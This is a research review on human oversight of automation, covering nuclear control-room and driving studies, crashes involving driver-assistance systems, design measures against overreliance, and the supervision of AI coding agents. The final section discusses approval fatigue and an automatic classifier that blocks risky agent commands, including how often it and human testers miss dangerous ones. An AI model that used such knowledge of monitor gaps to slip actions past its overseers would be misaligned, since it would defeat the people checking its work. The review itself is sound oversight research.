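| Failure rate | Extra savings over that many batches | Extra loss from one failure | Net effect of the fuller version |
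| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 500 | £19,960 | £60,000 | £40,040 worse |
| 1 in 5,000 | £199,960 | £60,000 | £139,960 better |

If a failure could destroy the plant, with an extra loss of £60 million, the software would have to fail less than once in 1.5 million batches. A manager could not establish such a low rate from the plant's own records, and would have to rely on tests and engineering estimates or keep the operator involved in choosing the response.

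### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students doing simplified tasks. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that it fell with automation. But those experiments also had problems. One had only six participants, and another had only three in each condition.

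Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, had better data from a full simulator of a nuclear control room. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports how licensed crews performed there with computerised operating procedures. Eight three-person crews each worked through four scenarios. They followed the procedures by hand in one condition and had increasing help from software in the other three.

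Each scenario began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew could deal with it by closing a separate block valve. A new disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief valve back into use, so the crew had to handle the same fault again while other problems built up.

Awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the fault. However, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and poorer cooperation with the software as automation increased, according to the researchers' slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

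The slides also describe a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. Experts then examined these cases, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

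Another study ranked six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, based on how many automatic devices were active, how long the devices ran and how often operators took over from them manually. Different formulas gave such different rankings that almost any order was possible. A rule about the effects of "more automation" is not much help to engineers if they cannot agree which of two situations is more automated.

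### What counts as a failure

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The stuck valve was a fault in the plant, not in the procedure software, and software that helps crews manage faults might well help them manage this one. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives a wrong instruction, such as telling the crew to open a valve that should stay closed.

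They also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings were, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the researchers had not measured routine performance, and that the operators' complaints deserved more weight.

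Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios, which greatly increased statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They also thought it unfair to reject their measure of awareness when the 2014 meta-analysis had counted several kinds of error as lost awareness. The extra data weaken the criticism that they had too little data, but neither argument shows that a rating of importance measures what an operator knows at the moment of a failure.

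Their answer on the type of failure is more persuasive. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly, and use three aviation events to show why. A faulty sensor, for example, can make a working autopilot do something dangerous. In their own experiment, the stuck valve kept the procedure software from moving to its next step, so the crew lost its help just as they would have if the software itself had failed.

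Endsley joined the dispute in 2024. She agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning on this point but sided with Wickens and colleagues on the other four. She added that crews who had dealt with one stuck valve would half expect another, and that working through a checklist leaves people less exposed to the problem than continuous control does. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the crews had plenty of other work, and that many were slow to think of the block valve or never did.

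Endsley also cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and attributed 58% of them to operators being out of the loop or lacking awareness. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of an automated system. But the list includes only flights that had an accident or incident, so it cannot show whether such lapses become more common as automation increases.

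The nuclear experiment is reasonable evidence that crews can handle a plant fault just as well with highly automated procedures, but it provides little evidence about crews whose software recommends the wrong step without indicating any doubt. Results on awareness also differ between nuclear experiments. In a Chinese experiment on emergency procedures, a high level of automation improved performance and reduced workload but also lowered awareness.

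### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would randomly assign professional crews to software that only analyses information or software that also chooses actions. Researchers would first measure routine performance, then freeze the simulation and ask the crews about the state of the plant. Later, half of the crews in each group would face a plant fault and the other half a wrong instruction from the software. If the lumberjack effect holds in real control rooms, crews whose software chose actions would do better in routine work, know less about the plant when the simulation froze, and recover more slowly, at least from the wrong instruction.

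Each crew could face only one failure. People often miss the first failure of a reliable machine and do better on later ones, so an experiment with several failures per crew mostly measures how people behave once they are suspicious. But researchers would then need about 64 crews in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. With three people per crew, that is 384 licensed operators for a single type of failure, and twice as many for both types.

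Several laboratories could share the work if they used the same scenarios. Smaller experiments could still detect a very large effect, but failing to find one would not rule out a moderate effect.

### Workload and attention in cars

Researchers have studied drivers far more than nuclear operators, who are harder to recruit. De Winter and colleagues reviewed studies of adaptive cruise control, which controls a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and of "highly automated" driving, in which the car also steers. The workload figures below come from 32 studies and the task figures from 12.

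| | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported workload, out of 100 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car, relative to manual driving | 100% | 112% | 261% |

Steering explains much of the difference. A driver who steers has to look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds, which leaves little time for anything else. Once the car steers too, the driver can look away for longer. Drivers with a reason to watch their surroundings could then become more aware than in manual driving, but those who took up other activities became less aware.

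Most of those studies used driving simulators or experimental systems. Many cars on sale now offer partial automation, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise at all times. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. They found no significant difference in workload between partial automation and manual driving. But drivers using the automation were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone.

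The workload results differ partly because the 2014 review included cars that did not need constant supervision. The workload scores in the table also come only from questionnaires, while Vasta and Biondi combined questionnaires with measures such as brain activity, heart rate and reaction times. These measures can conflict. In one study of 16 drivers, people said partial automation was less demanding but reacted more slowly to a signal they had to watch or listen for. Slow reactions usually indicate a high workload, though some researchers have interpreted them as a sign that drivers had too little to do and were losing focus. An average of "no difference" could therefore hide a mix of drivers who were working hard to supervise the car and drivers who had stopped trying to.

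The effects of automation can also take time to appear. In a simulator study of 48 people, reactions were slower with automation only after 40 minutes of driving. Another study followed 19 drivers for up to a year and found that when the automation was on, they looked away from the road for longer and were more likely to browse on their phones. A short test drive with a new system may not reveal such changes.

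Drivers who look away from the road do not necessarily lose awareness of it. They may turn the automation on when the road is quiet and glancing at a phone is less risky. In one simulator experiment, drivers with partial automation spent more time looking at clues to what other vehicles were about to do. Vasta and Biondi's results are therefore good evidence that drivers' attention moves away from the road, but weaker evidence about what drivers fail to notice as a result.

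### Taking back the wheel

Takeover experiments measure how drivers respond when an automated car hands back control. Typically, a driver in a simulator is reading or watching a video when the car alerts them to an obstacle ahead. The takeover time is how long they take to start steering or braking. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something they had to look at. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when the alert included a sound or vibration and not just a visual signal, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

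Drivers take over faster with practice, which suggests that these experiments underestimate how long a surprised driver would take. They also take over faster when the situation is urgent, so a slow takeover does not always mean the driver could not have taken over faster. Someone who sees no immediate danger may put their phone away before taking the wheel.

Drivers can also take over quickly but badly. In a 2017 experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, 34 people watched clips of traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then marked where the other cars were on a plan of the road. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver might therefore have both hands on the wheel some time before knowing whether the next lane is clear. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about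 94 metres in 3 seconds and 219 metres in 7.

Most of these experiments also warn the driver. On the road, the system may not detect a problem, and so may give no warning. Nothing then prompts a driver who is not watching to take over, so there is no takeover time to measure.

### Crashes

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When the software finally recognised the danger, it waited one second before responding, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. By then it was too late to avoid her.

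The safety driver was looking down at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

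The crash fits the prediction that people who supervise a mostly reliable machine stop watching it. It does not show that the driver would have been more aware with less automation, since people also use phones while driving ordinary cars. The comparison in Vasta and Biondi's review is stronger evidence on that point.

Hands-free systems in private cars depend on the same kind of supervision. Ford's BlueCruise steers on certain main roads while the driver watches. In January 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, stepped up an investigation of BlueCruise after two fatal night-time crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles. According to NHTSA, the system was designed to limit how it responded to stationary objects at 62 miles an hour or more, to reduce false detections. Drivers therefore had to notice stationary objects the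 car might not respond to, at speeds that left them little time to react.

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that one inquiry began after crashes in which the system did not alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. NHTSA moved that inquiry to a more advanced stage in spring 2026, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Another inquiry covers 58 incidents in which Teslas using the system reportedly broke traffic laws.

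In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police the self-driving software was on. But the NTSB reported in July that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, which suggests the software was not to blame. Investigators need the car's records as well as the driver's account before they can attribute such a crash to a failure of the automation or of the driver's attempt to take over from it.

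Condon reports 46 special NHTSA investigations over the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. These figures do not give a crash rate, because they leave out the miles driven safely with the technology on. Researchers would have to compare similar drivers on similar roads, with the system on and off, to find out whether partial automation makes crashes more likely.

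## Which design measures work

Drivers tend to look away when the car is steering, so carmakers have built systems that remind them to watch the road. Designers have proposed many other measures to reduce lost awareness, misplaced trust and fading skill. A good test of a measure includes moments when the machine is wrong or unavailable, because one that helps only while the machine works may leave the operator no better prepared for those moments. A good test also tracks drawbacks, such as lost time or good advice that people reject.

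### Reminding drivers to watch the road

A driver-monitoring system gives a warning when it detects signs that the driver has stopped supervising the car. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) compared the systems that seven carmakers sold in about 2017. Most used the driver's touch on the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane to gauge attention. Only Cadillac's used a driver-facing camera, and Infiniti's apparently gave no warnings about inattention.

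Tesla's warnings had the most stages. The car first displayed a message to hold the wheel, then beeped 15 and 25 seconds after the message appeared. At 30 seconds it began to slow down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive, and at 37 seconds it switched on its hazard lights. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 470 metres in the 15 seconds before the first beep.

Carmakers have changed these systems since, and cameras have become more common. But drivers adapt to reminders. In a study IIHS published in 2024, 14 people who used a Tesla for a month learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but they also took their hands off the wheel again sooner once the warnings stopped. The reminders changed what drivers did with their hands, but not necessarily whether they watched the road. A camera can check where drivers are looking, though they may still be thinking about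 something else. It is unclear how many crashes monitoring prevents.

Cabrall and colleagues surveyed influential research on keeping people engaged while they supervise automation. Around 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting operators' understanding or making better use of information from their surroundings. Fewer than about 5% recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether, although that is the only option that doesn't depend on keeping people attentive.

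### Sharing the steering

De Winter and colleagues have long disagreed over whether the driver and the car should steer together (shared control) or take turns (traded control), and their paper presents the disagreement as a debate.

Abbink argues that the driver and the automation should share the steering. The automation applies small forces to the steering wheel, which let the driver feel what it is about to do. A driver who disagrees can push against them without switching the system off. In a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been steering together with the automation stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to it ran off the road.

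De Winter argues for trading control rather than sharing it, partly because shared control improves ordinary driving so little. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which may cancel some of the benefit. And when the driver and the automation steer in different directions, the driver has to push against the wheel, and may get annoyed and turn the system off.

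Keeping a person involved can also make an emergency worse. In another simulator study, automation steered around a pedestrian. Drivers who shared control with it had collisions even when it worked correctly, because the manoeuvre depended on the right response from them too. De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest. The estimate was 10 collisions if the automation steered alone, 55 if it shared control and applied strong forces, and 228 if it shared control and applied weak ones.

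These experiments do not really conflict. Flemisch and colleagues tested whether drivers can recover when routine steering suddenly stops, while the emergency study tested who should steer once the automation has recognised a danger. A car could share routine steering with the driver and still take over completely to avoid a pedestrian. De Winter and colleagues mention such a combination but say it needs more research.

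Petermeijer proposes a compromise. The car would do all the steering on simple roads, where it can give plenty of warning or bring itself to a safe stop. The driver and the car would share the steering where traffic is complicated enough to make the automation fail unexpectedly. The proposal is plausible but mostly untested, although drivers preferred shared control to taking over when a car passed close to a parked vehicle on a test track.

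Petermeijer also warns that drivers with their hands on the wheel may still let their minds wander, though there is little evidence on whether they do. Shared control may also fail to protect skill. Research on how people learn movements has found that physically guiding them does not help them learn and may hinder them.

### Showing operators what they cannot see

Norman proposed better feedback as the remedy for lost awareness. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a test of this idea in air traffic control. A controller's radar screen shows aircraft from above, which makes their heights hard to picture. Software can suggest ways to keep two aircraft apart, such as telling one to climb.

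The study had 48 participants, all with some experience of air traffic control. They worked through several blocks of traffic in which the software's advice was always right. The software then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another. Half of the participants also had a side-view display of the traffic that showed each aircraft's height.

The extra display improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from the first piece of bad advice. People who had it also correctly answered more questions about where the aircraft were. Wickens calls the display a possible "free lunch" because it reduced the harm without making the software do less.

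This is encouraging evidence from a realistic task, but the display showed exactly the information people needed to spot this particular error. Designers in real workplaces do not know which error will come next, a difficulty Norman had also met when he considered monitors for fuel leaks. The study therefore supports giving operators information they lack, but provides less evidence about whether a general account of the software's reasoning would help.

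Wickens also describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm. Some participants moved the arm by hand, some had a line on the screen showing the recommended path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials without errors, the system received the wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. Participants with the autopilot had performed best in the routine trials but did worst when the path was wrong. The line alone had also improved routine performance, and it did very little extra harm when it was wrong. Letting the machine propose an action and a person carry it out may therefore be a reasonable compromise when the person has time to act.

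### Changing how much the machine does

Designers can let the amount of automation vary with the operator's workload. The machine takes on more tasks when the operator is overloaded and gives some back when the operator has little to do. Giving tasks back should prevent boredom and keep skills in use. In adaptive automation, the machine triggers these changes, for example based on the operator's heart rate or recent mistakes, while in adaptable automation the operator chooses when to make them.

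*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 14 studies and found no consistent benefit. One study found better performance when the machine made the changes, but lower workload, better awareness and more trust when the operator did. Another, which simulated tracking ships from a submarine, found that neither arrangement could maximise performance while maintaining awareness. A few found no significant difference in performance between adaptive and ordinary systems.

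Both kinds have drawbacks. If the machine reassigns tasks too often, it disrupts the operator's work. If the operator decides, they may be too busy to ask for help when they need it most. Operators in these studies tended to change the settings as little as possible, so they learned little about what the automation could do. Saghafian and colleagues add that most research on automation's effects covers normal operation, and little covers breakdowns. There is therefore little evidence that operators who regularly get tasks back will cope better in an emergency.

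### Displays of confidence

An operator who knows when a machine is likely to be wrong can concentrate on checking those cases. Suppose an AI assistant makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers and marks 100 of the answers as doubtful. If 40 of the errors are in the marked answers, a user who checks only those will see most of the errors. If the marks are no better than chance, the user will see about 5 errors, and may be less careful with the other 900 answers than someone who had no marks.

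Much depends on whether the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, notes that the neural networks behind modern AI can be confident when wrong and unsure when right. It also cites a 2020 medical study in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came with a confidence score.

People may not believe the score, either. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI advice and found that showing the AI's confidence did not significantly increase trust. One participant was unsure whether to trust the confidence level. But people may have been right to doubt the advice, so a better test is whether they reject more wrong answers. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people who saw a message when the AI was unsure rejected no more wrong answers than people who saw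 only an explanation.

The traffic-light rating that Qazi and colleagues tested with doctors helped, perhaps because it drew on other language models. Ratings from other models may be more useful than a model's rating of its own answer, but they will not catch mistakes that all the models share.

### Explanations

In early studies, explanations did not solve misplaced trust, although designers had expected people to read the machine's reasons and reject the bad ones. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Many people seem to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without examining its content.

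*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later set of five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A line drawn through a maze, for example, lets anyone check the route at a glance, but a doctor may take as long to verify a paragraph of medical reasoning as to make the diagnosis.

The same condition may explain why, in another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, people relied on wrong answers less when they saw the AI's complete solution than when they saw part of it and had to work out the rest. The complete solution gave them something they could check, while the partial one made them do more of the reasoning, though it still worked better than no explanation.

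Trials with language models fit this pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), each participant answered eight questions with help from an AI system. Some of the system's answers were wrong, and only some included explanations or links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and self-contradictory explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

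Sources can also mislead. Chanda and colleagues found that doctors gave up correct answers because a citation seemed to support a wrong one. When a citation links to a long guideline, the doctor still has to find the relevant sentence. Displaying that sentence next to the claim would make checking quicker and make it easier to notice when the source does not contain the claimed fact.

### Forcing steps

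A forcing step makes people think before they can accept the machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, but it failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

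In some versions, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing steps made them choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three worked about equally well. These figures concern the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
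| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people given these steps still did much worse than those who had no AI.

The last row is less favourable because forcing steps made no real difference to overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing step and 72% without one. People seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad. A forcing step could therefore be worthwhile for tasks where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

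People rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They were also slightly less keen to use them often, though this difference could be due to chance. Across all the versions, people who most wanted to use the system tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which also involved choosing the best replacement, only people who said they enjoyed demanding thought clearly benefited from the forcing steps.

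*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, lists forcing steps among the few measures with positive results. However, *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Forcing steps are also unproven on longer work by language models. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

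The group that considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that considered changes accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance, but the comparison with the control group does not support that conclusion.

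The researchers also ran an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, the odds of giving correct feedback were less than half as high with the questions about assumptions as with no questions, and people did better on the tasks with errors. Both findings contradict the unadjusted results. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in one of the analyses. Until someone resolves this, the trial can't show whether the questions help.

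The study does show that people can misjudge what helps them. Participants caught fewer errors with the questions about changes than with those about assumptions, but rated the questions about changes as more helpful.

### Hints instead of answers

Designers who want to protect skill have to leave people some of the work. Bastani and colleagues tested this in a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised as usual, with their notes and textbooks. Some could use an unrestricted chatbot, which would give them the answer if they asked. Others used a tutor that ran on the same model, GPT-4, but gave hints. The tutor also had correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes to draw on. All the students then took an exam without AI.

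Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports these results, compared with students who had no AI:

| | Practice scores | Later exam scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative changes. For example, if students without AI averaged 50 out of 100 in the exam, a 17% fall would mean an average of 41.5.

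The trial is strong evidence that the unrestricted chatbot harmed learning, because the students did not choose which kind of practice they had. It also shows why schools cannot judge such a tool by the quality of the work students produce with it. Schools cannot rely on students' impressions either, because those who used the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less.

The tutor avoided the loss but produced no clear gain. Students' practice scores more than doubled, but they did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The trial can't show which feature of the tutor mattered most. The tutor gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions, while the unrestricted chatbot sometimes made mistakes that students could copy. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but students could still copy its answers without learning the method.

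The trial covered only a short period, so it cannot show what would happen to students who used either tool for years.

### Training with AI that leaves the decision to the worker

*Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues, 2024) compared different amounts of AI help during training for factory work. In the experiment, 102 university students learned to check snowshoes for faults and finish assembling them. Each student practised on 30 snowshoes, six of which were faulty. Some students had no AI, some had AI that suggested whether a snowshoe was faulty but left the decision to them, and others had AI that made the decision.

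When students later worked without AI, those who had trained with the fully automated version were worse at detecting faults than those who had made the decisions themselves with AI suggestions. As in the mathematics trial, students who had trained with the more limited AI did about as well as those who had trained with no AI.

The evidence is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. The published statistics imply that the test without AI compared only about 33 students, or 11 per group, because the others went on to different versions of the task. The AI that made the decisions was always right, whereas the AI that made suggestions missed one of the six faults, and students knew how reliable the AI was. Students who received suggestions may have learned more because they had a reason to check the snowshoes, rather than because they made the final decision.

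This is one of the few experiments to measure both how the work felt and what people could do afterwards. Students felt more in control and found the training more meaningful when the AI only made suggestions than when it made the decisions, as one would expect from the user experience argument. But their ratings of how absorbed or energetic they felt did not differ significantly, and the experiment cannot show that feeling in control was what helped them learn.

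### What the measures cost

| Measure | Problem | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention reminders | Awareness | Moderate for a quick response from drivers; weak for real attention or fewer crashes | Interruptions |
| Shared steering | Awareness and skill | Moderate for recovery from sudden failures in simulators; weak for skill | Effort, and conflicts over the wheel |
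| Displays of missing information | Awareness | Promising, from one realistic study | Designers must know what operators will need |
| Adaptive automation | Awareness and skill | Weak and inconsistent | Disruptive changes of task |
| Confidence displays | Trust | Mixed | False reassurance when the machine is confidently wrong |
| Explanations and sources | Trust | Good where checking is easy; elsewhere they can do harm | Time to read and check |
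| Forcing steps | Trust | Good in one experiment; weak with language models so far | Slower work, and some good advice rejected |
| Hints instead of answers | Skill | Good for avoiding a loss; no clear gain | Slower answers |
| AI suggestions during training | Skill | Weak, from one small comparison | Less help during practice |

Good design can sometimes reduce each of the three problems, but several of the measures make a product slower or less pleasant to use. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that a review of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A company that picks whichever of two versions of an assistant users say they like better may well pick the one that makes them think less.

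Safety and enjoyment don't always conflict. The side-on display improved controllers' routine work as well as their response to bad advice, and the students checking snowshoes preferred some aspects of the training that taught them more. But a good experience here means having useful information and a real part in the work. Designers who instead try to minimize workers' effort are likely to make overreliance and skill loss worse.

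Designers can reduce the burden on workers by reserving the most demanding measures for the cases that need them. A 30-second wait before each of 100 answers takes 50 minutes, while the same wait before only the ten riskiest takes five. Identifying the risky answers requires accurate confidence estimates, which language models often lack. An approximate rule may be good enough, such as adding the wait whenever a mistake would be expensive or impossible to undo.

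Whether a design measure works also depends on who chooses the product. A hospital can require doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, and an airline can require pilots to practise without the autopilot. Both have reason to do so because they would have to deal with the consequences of a serious mistake. A student doing homework alone can close a tutoring program that gives hints and open a chatbot that gives the answer.

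## Supervising AI agents

An AI agent acts on its own answers by running programs, editing files and filling in forms, whereas a chatbot leaves its user to decide what to do with an answer. InfoQ (2026) lists tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model can do directly in software, including updating customer records, analysing data, and installing and testing programs. Programming is the main use of agents so far, accounting for nearly half of the agent actions sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

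Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop sometimes charges tax twice. The agent searches the code, makes a plan, changes several files and runs the shop's tests. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries something else. It may stop to ask a question or to get permission to run a command. After a few minutes or hours, it returns the new code with a summary.

A programmer who fixes an error by hand learns which explanations were wrong and which parts of the fix are doubtful, but one who receives the finished code has to work this out from the changes. The operators Bainbridge described came in early to learn what the plant was doing, and a programmer running four agents may have to catch up in the same way several times an hour. Programmers can usually take longer over this than pilots can, but the agents keep producing more code for them to read.

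Programmers who supervise agents also get less practice. In the trial of 52 engineers, those who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library, especially about how to find errors. An agent does even more of the work, because it also runs the tests and corrects its own mistakes. Programmers may therefore be losing the skill they need to check its code.

### Approving out of habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

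A 97% approval rate does not prove that people were careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who judges every command perfectly will approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, researchers have to know which ones are dangerous.

Anthropic had an outside firm run such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.) Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic check, an AI classifier that blocks risky actions. Its figures imply these results:

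| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Having the testers review commands after the check would have added little, since they caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had handled 50 or more requests. This looks like growing habit, although people who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't fully explain the misses.

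The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the test measured. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most requests with the automatic check. The results do not show how many safe commands the check would have blocked. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests do not keep people safe. But he points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

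### How often people step in

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

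Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that users can approve fewer actions without giving up supervision. But someone who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Also, the people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the beginning.

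Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In about 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical information or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This could help a supervisor who is not watching closely, but only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not.

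The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

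Usage data cannot show whether people were paying attention. A programmer who watches an agent for ten minutes without intervening leaves the same record as one who has left the desk. The data also do not show which of the agent's actions were wrong, so researchers cannot use them to calculate how often people rely on the agent appropriately. They cover one company's products, and Claude itself did much of the classification. Anthropic also cannot see checks made elsewhere, such as a colleague's review of the finished code.

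### Twice as much code to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines those later reviews at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

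At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. They compared developers within the same month and estimated that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the study can't show how much of it was due to AI.

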